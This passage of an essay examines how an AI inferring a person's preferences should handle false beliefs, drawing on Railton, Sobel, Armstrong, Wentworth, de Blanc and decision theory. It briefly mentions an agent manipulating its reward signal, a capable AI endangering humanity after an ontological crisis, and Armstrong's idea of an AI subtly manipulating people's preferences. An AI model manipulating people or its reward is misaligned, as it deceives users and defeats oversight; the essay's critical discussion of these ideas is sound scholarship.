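He called these measures ad hoc and expected to replace them. They have no units, so they can't be used to set a limit on muddle. Arbital also warns that extrapolated volition is far too difficult a goal for anyone's first advanced AI, partly because even "know more" seems complicated and dependent on values.

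### When the facts change a person's tastes

The informed-preference test usually agrees with tracing a wish back to its reasons. Lonnie wants milk to settle his stomach, but clear fluids will do that better, so both methods select clear fluids. The two methods can disagree when learning a fact changes what someone likes.

Suppose Nadia enjoys a cheap wine with a musty smell. She believes the grape should smell this way, but the smell comes from mould in the cellar. If she learned to recognise the fault, she would notice it in every glass and stop enjoying the wine. A better wine costs more, and the extra cost matters to her as much as 4 units of enjoyment. Her enjoyment is as follows.

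| | Cheap wine | Better wine |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia as she is now | 8 | 8 − 4 = 4 |
| Nadia after learning about the fault | 3 | 9 − 4 = 5 |

If the AI traces Nadia's wish back to enjoyment, it buys the cheap wine. If it asks what she would choose for herself if she knew the facts, it buys the better one, but she would then pay more without enjoying herself any more. Railton avoids this problem by asking what an informed Nadia would advise her present self to choose, which would be the cheap wine. This works only if she can set aside her new tastes when giving advice, and Railton admits that this may be psychologically impossible.

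The answer changes if Nadia is about to take a wine course, because she will soon have the new tastes anyway. It also changes if she wants the wine to be good as well as enjoyable. Her false belief then keeps one of her wishes from being met even while she enjoys drinking it, and an AI that follows that wish may also choose the better wine.

The two methods can also disagree when a person is mistaken about themselves. In an example from Arbital, someone campaigns to outlaw green shoes and thinks they do it out of goodness. If they could see a printout of their emotions, they would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and would change their mind. An AI that traced the campaign back to its reasons would find the bitterness and might treat it as an underlying preference and keep working for the ban, but an AI that asked what the person would want if they knew themselves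 better would stop.

### Can one mind take in all the facts?

The AI has to imagine H learning the facts in some form, and the form can affect what H would want. It could imagine telling H that one in four people in H's position end up happy, or that three in four don't. These statements are equivalent, but H might persevere after hearing one and give up after hearing the other.

Arbital discusses a similar problem, in which someone prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper could ask what this person would want after learning that their preferences are circular. If the answer varies wildly with how the helper explains the circularity, the page suggests something simpler, such as letting the person choose from all three toppings at once. An AI advising H could likewise try many fair ways of presenting the facts, and rely on the result only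 if H would reach the same decision each time.

Railton accepts that informing people, like questioning them, can disturb the interests we are trying to discover, and says we need a theory of how this interference works. That is reasonable when the disturbance hides a settled preference. But if H has no settled preference until someone presents the facts, there is no earlier settled preference to recover.

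Another problem is that some facts are about what an experience is like. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the full-information approach is unworkable. In one of his examples, an informed person has to compare all of their possible first kisses. After the first few, they could no longer experience a kiss as someone who had never kissed anyone. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's more general point that the limits which idealisation removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Inexperience is part of what makes a first kiss matter, so a person who knew everything about kissing might be a poor judge of one.

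What a person would want if they knew the facts is harder still to work out when the choice is between whole lives. In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) considers choices between a religious life and a secular one, or between the arts and business. She asks how we could compare what we would love and hate as the different people these choices would make us. H might value companionship most after ten years with a partner, but independence after ten years alone. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes the problem as finding a stable standard of well-being when the preferences that set it are unstable.

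For small choices, there is a good reply. Sobel describes a test of which ice cream someone likes best, in which the taster cleans their palate between flavours, starts each one equally hungry, and tries them in varying orders. This works because a spoonful of ice cream hardly changes the person who eats it. A relationship might change H a lot. Comparing only two options makes the task smaller, but H could still end up with different standards under each option.

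L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience concerns the same difficulty from the chooser's side. *Epistemically Transformative Experience* (Friedman, 2015) quotes her definitions of two kinds of transformative experience. An epistemically transformative experience teaches someone something they couldn't have learned without having it, such as what it is like to see a new colour. A personally transformative experience changes someone's core preferences or their sense of being themselves. Having a child could be both kinds of experience.

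According to Friedman, Paul argues that a preference is rational only if it rests on information about the outcomes. We normally get that information by imagining what each outcome would be like for us, but we can't properly imagine a kind of experience we have never had. We could rely on testimony or statistics instead, but Paul thinks this would alienate us from our own choices. So we can't make some of the most important decisions of our lives both rationally and authentically.

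Friedman replies that partial information is often enough. Someone who has never been mauled by a shark can rationally prefer not to be, and nobody takes seriously the possibility that they are the one person who would find it ecstatic. People deciding whether to have a child also know a lot, including what it costs and what other parents report, and they have reasons that don't depend on exactly how being a parent would feel. She also doubts that acting on a deeply held desire is inauthentic just because the desire didn't come from imagining the outcome.

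Her reply matters for AI because an AI's forecast would be the kind of outside evidence that worries Paul. If H has good reason to trust the forecast, H doesn't need to know exactly how the relationship would feel. But Friedman's paper focuses on experiences that teach people something new. When an experience changes someone's core preferences, even a perfect forecast doesn't settle whether the AI should use the old preferences or the new ones.

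### Why should the informed version decide?

Suppose an AI could predict perfectly what an informed H would want. It would still need a reason to follow that prediction instead of what H wants now. David Enoch argued in *Why Idealize?* (2005) that this reason is hard to give if what is good for people depends on their desires. Sobel quotes his comparison with a watch. It makes sense to put a new battery in a watch because there is a correct time for it to show. But if the time depended on the watch, a new battery couldn't make it more accurate, because whatever it showed would already be correct. Similarly, if H's desires make things good for H, it is unclear what better-informed desires would be more accurate about. And if something else makes things good for H, the AI could try to learn about that directly.

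Sobel answers that a desire can be based on an accurate or inaccurate picture of what the option would be like, which is a fact that doesn't depend on anyone's desires. Someone who wants an option because they have a false picture of it wants the option as they imagine it, not as it is. On this view, H now wants a relationship that brings happiness and respect, and the one on offer doesn't. An informed desire also doesn't have to feel alien. When visitors ask local people which restaurants are good, they don't worry that the answer will give them someone else's desires.

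He also denies that philosophers chose informed desires as their test just to get the answers they already believed in, since anyone trying to do that would hardly pick one whose results are so hard to know. This is a fair point against Enoch, but that difficulty is a serious problem for an AI that has to find out the results.

Enoch replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Loeb (1995) had already argued that full-information theories appeal to two intuitions, one about motivation and one about knowledge, and that people should reject these theories. Dorsey holds that desire-based theories require idealisation, but not the usual kind. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, doubts that Railton's account can achieve all its goals.

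Sobel's answer supports giving H accurate information about the relationship, but it doesn't by itself support making H cleverer or kinder, because H could have accurate beliefs about the relationship without either change.

What an informed H would want may also depend on the order in which H learns the facts. Suppose one version of H first meets couples whose relationships failed, and another first meets couples who stayed together. Both eventually learn the same facts, but they may end up wanting different things because what they learned first shaped how they reacted to the rest. We can't settle this by asking which order an informed H would approve of, because each version may approve of the order that produced it. The present H could choose, but may have no opinion about this, or a bad one.

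Perhaps most informed versions of H would agree about the relationship even if they disagreed about much else. Arbital recommends something similar for groups of people. If everyone's extrapolated wishes rule out destroying humanity, the AI should prevent anyone from doing it, but if those wishes differ on pizza toppings, it should leave the toppings alone. An AI could likewise act on whatever the different versions of H have in common, but if they split evenly over the relationship, the test gives H no answer.

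### Correcting only the facts that matter

Many of these problems get worse as the AI adds more information, so it could try adding as little as possible. It would correct only the false beliefs that affect this choice and leave H otherwise unchanged. Fred only needs to know where the diamond is, and the gin drinker only needs to know what is in the bottle.

Sobel notes that in the petrol case, the information only shows the man how to get something he already wants. Donald Hubin bases a theory on this idea. He counts only people's actual intrinsic desires, and treats disappointment as a sign that the person never intrinsically desired what they got. Enoch objects that Hubin also has to justify counting some actual desires and not others. Enoch is right, but anyone who traces wishes back to their reasons has to justify the same choice. The modest version of the test is therefore very close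 to that method.

An AI that asks what a person would want if they knew the facts still has to decide which facts are relevant. A fact should count only if learning it would change the person's choice and it bears on something they already care about, such as whether their food is safe or will taste good. Changing the choice isn't enough, because a detailed description of what happens in the stomach might put someone off their dinner without correcting any mistake about the meal.

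Checking facts one at a time can also miss relevant ones. On the figures we used earlier, H values the relationship at 7.2. Correcting only the belief about happiness would reduce this to 1.7, correcting only the belief about respect would reduce it to 6, and correcting both would reduce it to 0.5. If H's alternative is worth 2, correcting the belief about happiness is enough to change H's choice. But if the alternative is worth 1.6, the choice changes only when both beliefs are corrected. In that case, an AI that looked for a single decisive fact would find none and leave H to make the mistake.

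A further fact can reverse the effect of a correction. Suppose H learns that people with this partner are usually unhappy, and no longer wants the relationship. H then learns that the partner's night shifts caused the unhappiness, and that they end next month. If the AI had stopped at the first fact, it would have used a true statement to talk H out of a good relationship.

The AI would first have to predict what H would choose if H knew everything the AI knows about the outcomes H cares about. It would then have to look for the smallest set of corrections to H's beliefs that leads to the same choice. H would have to take in only those corrections, even if the AI had to consider much more.

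This makes relevance depend on what H cares about. A partner's debts matter much more if H cares about money. So the AI needs to know some of H's preferences before it can decide which facts to use to work out the rest. This is easy in the orange juice case, because the friend can safely assume that the person is thirsty. For H, the AI again needs an accurate account of H's reasons.

Correcting so few facts reduces the other problems but doesn't remove them. The AI still has to choose how to describe H's chances, but it has fewer descriptions to choose between. It doesn't need to convey exactly how a life H has never lived would feel. Different informed versions of H can also differ less from one another, because each differs from the present H by only one or two beliefs.

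A drawback of the modest test is that the AI will ignore some things that would turn out to be good for H. It could still recommend pineapple, because H already cares about enjoying food. But if the relationship would lead H to love having children, and H has no interest in children now, the AI would give that love no weight, because H will have it only if H goes ahead with the relationship.

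## What if the belief cannot be removed without losing the preference?

Fred still wants the diamond after he learns which box it is in, and H still wants happiness and respect after learning that the relationship won't bring them. The AI can still pursue these things once the mistake is corrected. But some wishes are about something the person falsely believes exists, and correcting that belief seems to leave the AI with nothing to pursue.

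Armstrong's example is a religious believer who longs to be in heaven singing the praise of God. Armstrong, who is an atheist, asks religious readers to imagine a god from a religion they think is false. If the god does not exist, no AI can grant the wish, and a believer who knew the facts would no longer have it.

### Taking a wish apart

Armstrong treats the longing as several preferences that the believer experiences as one. The believer may think humility is good, find something valuable in holiness, enjoy the ecstasy of worship, and feel that people should praise God out of gratitude. An AI could then deal with each separately.

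Humility and ecstasy need no correction, because people can have both in a world without God. If the believer only ever feels grateful to God, Armstrong would delete the preference for gratitude as an error. But if the believer also feels grateful to parents and teachers, gratitude to God was one case of a wider preference, which he would keep. Holiness is too vague to use, so he would split it further, into parts such as rituals, feelings of transcendence and spiritual experiences.

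A concept like "holiness" may seem more attractive than the rituals and feelings that make it up, which psychologists would call a halo effect. Armstrong would give most weight to the believer's preferences about those parts, but he would still count the believer's enjoyment of the feeling that something is holy.

The believer also assumes they would still be themselves in heaven. Nobody alive could sing praises for eternity, or would enjoy it much after the first few hours. The believer may expect God's presence to change what they want, but then their sense of humour, favourite films and sexual tastes would stop mattering, and the believer hasn't pictured this. Armstrong considers this the main error in the wish, and it would be an error even if God existed.

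He then applies the same test to his own wish for a world in which people spontaneously help each other with their problems. This wish also assumes that people would stay much as they are, but the assumption is more plausible here because people cooperate far more often than they sing hymns for days on end. The bigger problem is that he had assumed spontaneous help would be as efficient as markets. If he noticed the likely loss of efficiency and still wanted such a world, his preference would no longer be wrong, and he says he does still mildly want it. He would then weigh efficiency against the wish.

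The AI can look for what a person has taken for granted, point it out, and see whether they still have the wish. This works well for Armstrong's own wish, but I doubt it works as well for the believer's, because the parts of that wish may depend on the whole. The believer wants to be humble before God, and may feel ecstatic in worship only because they think God is listening. If the AI offered them a good choir and a chance to thank their parents, they would probably say that the most important thing was missing.

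The AI could instead make the wish conditional, as Armstrong's rule allows: "if God existed, I would want to praise God". That is accurate, but an AI that was certain there is no God would never act on it. Nobody can settle whether God exists by checking a label, as they could with a bottle of petrol, so an AI that took atheism for granted would be using a disputed belief to rewrite the wishes of a large part of humanity.

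Wishes for "natural" products are a more ordinary example. The idea of naturalness makes sense in a food shop, but Armstrong thinks it stops making sense in unfamiliar situations. People who use the word usually assume that natural things are healthy, traditional and non-polluting, and an AI can apply those three ideas much more widely. Someone who rejects artificial genetic modification might accept a plant with the same genes produced by selective breeding if they object only to the laboratory technique. If they object to people redesigning plants at all, the selectively bred plant won't satisfy them either.

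### Valuing things that aren't there

The believer is an extreme case of a difficulty that John Wentworth, in *The Pointers Problem*, considers central to AI alignment. People value things in their own model of the world, and they infer most of those things from what they see and hear. For example, we infer another person's happiness from a smile, and sometimes we are wrong. Statisticians call a quantity that is in a model but is not directly observed a latent variable.

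People also want the thing itself, not just an impression of it. If H wants a partner to be happy, a partner who only acts happy doesn't satisfy that preference. Wentworth gives an example of how an AI could miss this. The AI shows people pictures from possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People rank worlds low when they see mass graves on the news, but they don't notice a genocide that the pictures leave out. The AI might conclude that people want genocides to stay out of the news.

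The remedy seems to be for the AI to pursue what people actually value, but this is hard to apply to someone who wants ghosts to be happy, because there are no ghosts. The AI will make bad predictions if it uses this person's model of the world, but its own, better model contains no ghosts for the wish to refer to.

H's mistake is much milder than that of someone whose preferences are about ghosts, which don't exist. Relationships, happiness and respect all exist, and H is wrong only about how likely one is to lead to the others.

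If ghosts are a small part of a person's life, the AI can ignore them and attend to the person's other wishes, since there are no ghosts to be unhappy. But someone's reasons for working hard, telling the truth and treating relatives well might all concern the ghosts of their ancestors. Such a person may have no settled view about how to live without ghosts, and may not trust their own first reaction to learning the truth.

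Most of what people care about isn't like this. Wentworth points out that even an alien with a very different model of the world could recognise trees, because examining one tree tells you something about others. The AI has to work out which of a person's ideas correspond to something real, and to what, but Wentworth doesn't claim to know how it would do this.

Cases like depression fall between trees and ghosts. Many psychologists think depression is a group of symptoms that reinforce each other, though people talk about it as one underlying condition. An AI's detailed model of the symptoms might have no single item called "depression". The AI could still help someone who wants to be free of depression, because that person can accept that an expert understands the condition better than they do. The AI could look for a model that the person would accept as a better guide to what they care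 about. H's idea of respect may well be like this, since it could cover being listened to, admired and trusted. The approach fails for ghosts, because someone who cares about ghosts is unlikely to accept a model that contains no ghosts as a better guide to them.

### Carrying a goal into a new model

An AI can face the same difficulty when it learns that its model of the world was wrong. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology is an agent's model of what exists and how those things behave. In one of his examples, an agent must keep a region of space at a certain temperature. It uses classical physics, so its goal is defined in terms of the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model, which may not include atoms at all, it can no longer tell which states satisfy the goal.

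A designer could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, such as a reward signal, because those stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because we care about the effect on the world, and the signal is only a proxy that the agent might manipulate.

He proposes translating the goal instead. The agent builds a map, φ, which takes each state s in the new model to one or more states in the old model, with a probability for each. If U(t) is the value of state t in the old model, the value of s in the new one is:

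U_new(s) = φ(t₁|s)U(t₁) + … + φ(tₙ|s)U(tₙ)

To find a good φ, the agent also builds a map in the other direction. If it translates a state from the new model into the old one, predicts the result of an action there, and translates that result back, the answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold when it starts from the old model, and the two models should predict similar observations. The agent searches for the pair of maps that minimises the total mismatch.

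De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. His program searched for a map between the old and new positions ten times, from random starting points. The best map matched the new ends to the old ends and the positions next to them to their old counterparts, and split the new middle position about equally between the old middle two. The right end therefore keeps its value of 1 and everything else gets 0, as we would expect. If the agent had wanted the second position from the left, the same map would give the new second position a value of 1 and the middle position about 0.5.

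He calls the method ad hoc. It applies only to models with a finite number of states, and it takes too much computation for large ones. He leaves open what to do if the agent's sensors change, or if the original goal assigns values to only some states.

De Blanc's method is also a problem for human wishes because it finds the closest match even when nothing in the new model is a good match. Suppose a person wants to please ghosts that they believe cause draughts and creaking floorboards. An AI might match the ghosts to whatever really causes these, such as the central heating, and try to please that instead. A large remaining mismatch would be a warning that the ghosts have no counterpart, but de Blanc doesn't say how large it would have to be.

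*Ontological Crisis*, a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong, describes two possible outcomes if a very capable AI handles such a crisis badly. The AI might keep pursuing its old goals and endanger humanity, or it might become unable to make sense of the world and be harmless.

### Do people have these crises?

In *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, Wei Dai (2012) imagines a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. A prankster replaces the robot's model of everyday objects with particle physics. The robot's goal refers to coins, but the new model doesn't list any, so the robot crashes.

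Wei Dai thinks people are in a similar position. Our everyday models divide the world into ourselves, other people and mindless matter, and we think of pain as a label attached to a person, but physics has no such labels. People avoid the crisis by keeping the everyday model and using physics only when they need it, so they still eat apples after learning that apples consist of atoms. He doubts that this will still work if people can one day copy or merge minds.

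The wiki cited loss of faith in God as a crisis that people come through. Wei Dai thinks it is a mild case at most, because a world of people and matter isn't very different from a world of gods, people and matter. One reader replied that learning something isn't real is much harder to cope with than learning it isn't fundamental.

Another reader's comment on the same essay suggests why. Suppose someone cares more about avoiding God's displeasure than about everything else put together. They will reject any option that is even slightly more likely to displease God, so their other preferences rarely affect their choices. If they stop believing in God, they have to choose using only those other preferences, but they may never have worked out how much career, friendship and comfort matter relative to one another. This makes loss of faith look more serious than Wei Dai allows. An AI that asked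 what a believer would want without the belief might be asking about preferences the believer has never formed.

Wei Dai also suggests there may be no principled way to translate human values into an accurate model of the world, since evolution put our everyday models together haphazardly. A reader thought the more likely problem was that too many translations would be acceptable. The practical result for the AI is similar, because it can't determine from the person's existing values which translation to use.

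### Beliefs that people want to keep

So far the belief has been about something the person wants. Sometimes people want the belief itself.

Ruth is comforted by her belief that her late father was proud of her, but he wasn't. She probably wants him to have been proud, which no AI can bring about, and also wants to go on believing that he was, which she can do until somebody corrects her. The modest test, which corrects only the beliefs that matter to a choice, goes wrong here because correcting Ruth's belief removes one of the preferences the AI is trying to identify. If she knew the truth, she could no longer want to keep the belief, so an AI using the test would wrongly conclude that the belief doesn't matter to her.

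An AI can partly avoid this by using Railton's version of the test, which asks what an informed Ruth would want for the Ruth who doesn't know. The informed Ruth might well want the present Ruth to keep her belief. But if the present Ruth is about to spend her savings on a memorial to her father's kindness, the informed Ruth might decide the comfort isn't worth the money.

Other beliefs help to make themselves true. People who are confident in a partner may be more patient and more committed, which makes the relationship more likely to last. Suppose H's real chance of a lasting relationship is 0.25 plus half of H's confidence (the numbers are invented). H's confidence is 0.9, so the real chance is 0.25 + 0.45 = 0.7. The AI tells H that the chance is 0.7, and H believes it, which lowers the real chance to 0.6. The AI corrects H again, and the chance falls to 0.55. This continues until H's confidence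 and the real chance both settle at 0.5, the only level of confidence that is accurate once H has it.

If a lasting relationship is worth 10 to H and a failed one is worth nothing, the relationship's expected value was 7 at the start and is 5 at the end. If the alternative is worth 6, H was right to choose the relationship while overconfident, but would be wrong to choose it after the corrections. The AI gave H an accurate figure each time, but its corrections lowered the relationship's value below that of the alternative.

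In other cases, more than one belief would be accurate. Suppose the relationship has a 0.7 chance of lasting if H trusts the partner and a 0.3 chance if H doesn't. If H trusts the partner and puts the chance at 0.7, H is right and wants the relationship. If H doesn't trust the partner and puts the chance at 0.3, H is also right, but prefers the alternative. Asking what H would want if H knew the facts therefore gives two answers. The AI could tell H how the chance depends on trust, which is true whether or not H trusts the partner, but people can't always decide to trust someone.

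The formula for derived preferences assumes that the real chances stay the same when the AI corrects H's estimate. This is false if H's confidence affects the outcome.

### Moral convictions

Leah turns down a well-paid job at a casino because she thinks gambling is wrong. An AI might have to correct this conviction if it is a belief, since it could be false, but there is nothing to correct if it is a preference.

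Philosophers disagree about whether moral convictions are beliefs. Cognitivists hold that they are, and that they can be true or false. Non-cognitivists hold that moral convictions express attitudes, such as disapproval. Error theorists agree with cognitivists that they are beliefs, but think all of them are false because there are no moral facts to make them true.

An AI that followed cognitivism would need to know whether gambling is wrong before it could say what an informed Leah would want. One that followed non-cognitivism would leave her conviction as it is. One that followed both error theory and Armstrong's rule would have to delete everyone's moral preferences or make them conditional, as in "if anything were wrong, I would avoid this job". This would serve people very badly, even if error theory is correct.

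Armstrong's agenda doesn't settle the matter. His procedure treats moral preferences like any others unless the person treats them differently. He also thinks people who believe in moral facts and people who don't would start in much the same way, by trying to organise their moral intuitions. That may be true of the early steps. For example, Leah might think nearly all casino customers are addicts, which the AI can check without taking a side on whether moral facts exist. But if she learns that most aren't, and still thinks it wrong to profit from those who are, the AI can no longer avoid that question.

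Ordinary language makes it harder to separate beliefs from preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* discusses what philosophers call thick concepts, such as health and beauty, which both describe and evaluate. Kindness is another. If H wrongly believes that a partner is kind, the mistake may be about how the partner behaves, or about whether that behaviour deserves to be called kind. Showing H more of the behaviour would not by itself correct the second mistake.

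### Is there a rational person underneath?

All of these methods assume that H has real preferences underneath the mistakes. Welfare economists have made the same assumption. Some start from people's choices, try to remove the effects of error, and treat what is left as what people really want. This is known as purifying preferences.

Other economists object that purification assumes there is a rational agent inside the person, with complete and consistent preferences that psychological errors distort. Psychology gives no evidence that such an agent exists, so we can't assume that there are consistent preferences behind an inconsistent choice.

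Suppose H agrees to another date when a friend calls the partner "steady", but declines when the friend calls the same person "predictable". Both words are accurate, so H has no false belief to correct. H may have no opinion independent of the wording, as with the two ways of describing H's chances of happiness.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* collects evidence that supports this objection. People's choices shift with how the options are presented, and people weigh losses more heavily than gains. The paper proposes that people construct preferences in three stages. They evaluate the options in several ways, such as by how enjoyable or how honest each one is, then try to weigh these judgements against each other, and then decide. The weighing sometimes fails. For example, someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and security in a country without political freedom may neither prefer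 one option nor be indifferent between them.

Yet the paper also recommends treating biases as the result of using limited time and thought sensibly, and linking people's preferences to how they would act if they were more thoughtful and informed. The second recommendation brings back an improved version of the person, and the critics could ask what evidence there is that this version would have settled preferences.

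Economists who still want to use people's choices as a guide to their welfare have a good reply. They can ask whether the person understood the options at the time, set aside the choices made under a misunderstanding, and rely on the rest. The man who reached for the petrol thought it was gin, so that choice isn't evidence of whether he likes petrol. His choices in bars, where the bottles contain what he thinks they contain, still count. Economists don't need to describe an inner agent to do this, only to establish that he was wrong about what was in the bottle.

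This method is enough for many false beliefs, provided the AI has evidence of the misunderstanding that doesn't rest on disapproval of the choice. It could ask H what living with this partner would involve and compare the answer with what is known about the partner. But the method also needs choices that the person made while understanding the options. H may never have made a similar choice with accurate beliefs, and the religious believer certainly hasn't chosen between heaven and its absence.

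The method gives no ranking where the remaining choices conflict. That seems right for "steady" and "predictable", because H hasn't made up their mind. The reply succeeds because its claim is weaker than purification's. An AI can identify some mistakes without assuming that the person has a complete set of preferences underneath them.

### Building preferences instead of finding them

Armstrong accepts much of the objection. He says his procedure constructs a person's utility function rather than discovering one that already existed. He thinks it would be very dangerous to assume otherwise, because the theories on which there is a single correct answer don't provide an effective way to find it. One reader of his agenda added that a person's preferences exist only in some model of that person, so the AI has no "actual preferences" to check its model against.

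People often say they thought they wanted something until they tried it. They may have discovered what they really wanted, learned what the thing was like, or changed their tastes when they tried it.

Even if the AI constructs H's preferences, some of H's beliefs are still false. The bottle contains petrol, for example, however anyone models the man who reaches for it. The designer has more freedom with something like the believer's gratitude to God, which one designer might delete and another might turn into gratitude towards people. Two careful AIs could then produce different utility functions for the same believer, and learning more about the believer would not show which was right.

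This freedom is risky, because people may reject what the AI constructs. Armstrong suggests involving them in the process so that they are more likely to accept the result. He also suggests that, if we were confident the result was safe, we might want the AI to subtly manipulate people's preferences towards it. A reader objected that people who found this out would trust the AI less and rebel more. On Armstrong's view, H has no real preferences for the AI to discover, so we can't object that the manipulated ones are inaccurate, and the AI needs a separate rule against manipulating H.

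## Can behaviour show whether a choice came from a belief or a preference?

Whether an AI discovers H's preferences or constructs them, most of its evidence will be what H does. That evidence is hard to interpret because the same behaviour fits several different combinations of beliefs and preferences, a problem called underdetermination. For example, when Ben, the shopper, takes a can of anchovies from the shelf, he may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains tuna. As de Font-Reaulx points out, he would take the same can either way.

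If Ben takes a can of anchovies and we already know he hates them, he probably misread the label. But if we learned that he hates them by watching him leave them on the shelf last week, he might have mistaken those cans for something else he dislikes. To learn his preferences from his behaviour, we have to assume at some point that he knew what he was looking at.

An AI that doesn't allow for false beliefs will conclude that people who fail because of a mistake wanted to fail. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) imagine a doctor who prescribes penicillin to a patient with a history of severe allergic reactions to it. Her intern knows about the allergy. If he assumes that all her beliefs are true, he has to conclude that she wants to harm the patient or that the patient is no longer allergic. It is more sensible to guess that she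 doesn't know about the allergy, so he should ask her.

The intern can guess correctly because doctors rarely want to harm their patients. Other cases offer no such clue.

### Two people who make the same bets

Ines and Omar can each have a free dinner after tonight's football match, but each must choose in advance whether to have it if the home team wins or if it loses (there are no draws). Both choose to have it if the team wins.

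Ines doesn't care about football and would enjoy the dinner equally whoever wins, but she thinks the home team will probably win. Omar supports the home team and thinks the chances are even, but he would enjoy the dinner much more after a win than after a defeat.

| | Ines | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Believed chance of a win | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Value of dinner after a win | 1 | 1.6 |
| Chance × value for a win | 0.8 | 0.8 |
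| Believed chance of a defeat | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Value of dinner after a defeat | 1 | 0.4 |
| Chance × value for a defeat | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Changing the terms of the bet doesn't help tell the two apart. Suppose a ticket gives its holder a chance *a* of getting the dinner after a win and a chance *b* after a defeat. Both value it at 0.8*a* + 0.2*b*, so they rank all such tickets in the same order.

Suppose an AI now has to choose for them, using the home team's real chance of winning, which is 0.3. For Ines, dinner after a win is worth 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 and dinner after a defeat is worth 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so the AI should change her choice. For Omar, dinner after a win is worth 0.3 × 1.6 = 0.48 and dinner after a defeat is worth 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, so the AI should keep his choice. If the AI's only information about them is their bets, it has no basis for treating them differently, and it will make the wrong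 choice for one of them.

Many other people could make these bets too. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives the general recipe. Start with someone who gives state *s* the probability p(s) and values an outcome at u. Replace p with any other probabilities q, as long as none of them is zero, and replace the value in each state with:

uₛ = [p(s) / q(s)] × u

Multiplying by q(s) to get the expected value cancels the q(s) in the denominator, so every bet keeps the same expected value. Omar's values come from Ines's in this way, since 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Using the true probabilities instead gives someone who values dinner at about 2.67 after a win and 0.29 after a defeat. This person makes the same bets as Ines and Omar but has the correct probabilities for the match. So we can't tell from the bets whether there is even a false belief to correct.

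H's wish for a relationship has the same structure. The formula for derived preferences multiplies how much H wants happiness by how much H thinks the relationship would raise the chance of it, which in our example was 10 × 0.5 = 5. Someone who wanted happiness five times as much, but expected the relationship to raise the chance by only 0.1, would also get 5, from 50 × 0.1. Suppose the relationship really raises the chance by 0.05 and has no effect on respect. Suppose also that both people value the relationship at 1 for its own sake, and that the alternative is worth 2 to each of them. The relationship is then worth 10 × 0.05 + 1 = 1.5 to H, who should choose the alternative, and 50 × 0.05 + 1 = 3.5 to the other person, who should choose the relationship.

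If two people make the same choice, an AI could watch what else each of them does to be happy, since the one who cares more about happiness should go to more trouble for it. But how much trouble people take also depends on how much they think it will help.

### Assuming that the prize is worth the same either way

Economists often infer beliefs from bets anyway. The standard theory comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1954 set out conditions under which an observer can describe a person's choices as maximising expected value. The observer can assign each event a single probability by assuming that each outcome is worth the same to the person in every state of the world, an assumption called state independence. If we assume that dinner is worth the same after a win as after a defeat, only Ines's column fits. We would then wrongly conclude that Omar also puts the chance of a win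 at 0.8.

Sometimes a person's choices show that the assumption is wrong. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) discusses a case that the economist Robert Aumann described in a letter to Savage. Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her, and we want to use his bets to find out how likely he thinks she is to survive. In one version, he thinks the chances are even, but he would be more cautious about money as a widower. An amount *x* is worth *x* to him if she lives, but only √*x* if she dies.

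Suppose he can bet on her death or on another event that has a one-in-ten chance and can happen only if she lives. With a prize of 100, the bet on her death is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5 and the other bet is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10, so he bets on the other event. With a prize of 9, the bet on her death is worth 1.5 and the other is worth 0.9, so he bets on her death. If his bets followed only his beliefs, the size of the prize wouldn't change which event he bet on. Savage's conditions rule out such reversals, so an observer would notice the problem.

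Suppose Mr Smith thinks his wife has a one in two chance of surviving an operation, and her death would halve the value of any amount of money to him. His bets would be perfectly consistent, but an observer using Savage's method would conclude that he put her chance of survival at two in three, because a prize would be worth twice as much to him if she survived. Baccelli imagines that Mr Smith is a surgeon and that his wife might decide whether to have the operation on the basis of his opinion, in which case this error could kill her.

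Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane devised another argument against inferring beliefs from bets, which Baccelli also explains. Suppose a dollar will be worth one euro if a treaty passes and half a euro if it fails. Suppose also that someone values money in proportion to its amount, and is indifferent between getting 100 dollars if the treaty passes and 100 dollars if it fails. If we assume that a dollar is worth the same to them either way, they must think the treaty has a one-in-two chance of passing. But in euros, they are indifferent between 100 euros if it passes and 50 euros if it fails. If we assume instead that a euro is worth the same to them either way, they must think the chance is one in three. The belief we infer from the same bets therefore depends on which currency we count in.

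Karni (1996), in *Probabilities and Beliefs*, calls state independence a tacit convention. Savage's conditions don't imply it, so the probabilities his theory produces may not represent what the person believes.

The convention is probably harmless for small bets on matters that the person doesn't care about. But an AI designed to correct people's mistakes will need it for marriages, illnesses and careers. It is least plausible there, because those change how much everything else is worth to the person.

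The same assumption comes up in research on assistance games, which are mathematical models of a robot that tries to satisfy a human's preferences without knowing them at first, and learns from the human's choices. The robot could split what it learns into beliefs and tastes using Savage's theory, which assumes state independence. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) instead have the robot learn the overall value of each option directly, without that assumption. If the choices fit Savage's assumption, beliefs and tastes can still be separated afterwards.

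In one of their examples, an employee of an online shop deals with a customer who wants a refund for a faulty product. She can refund the money at once, refuse, or ask the customer to send the product back for inspection. The robot may learn that she usually asks for the product back, but her behaviour won't show whether she suspects customers of lying or just cares a lot about the shop's returns policy.

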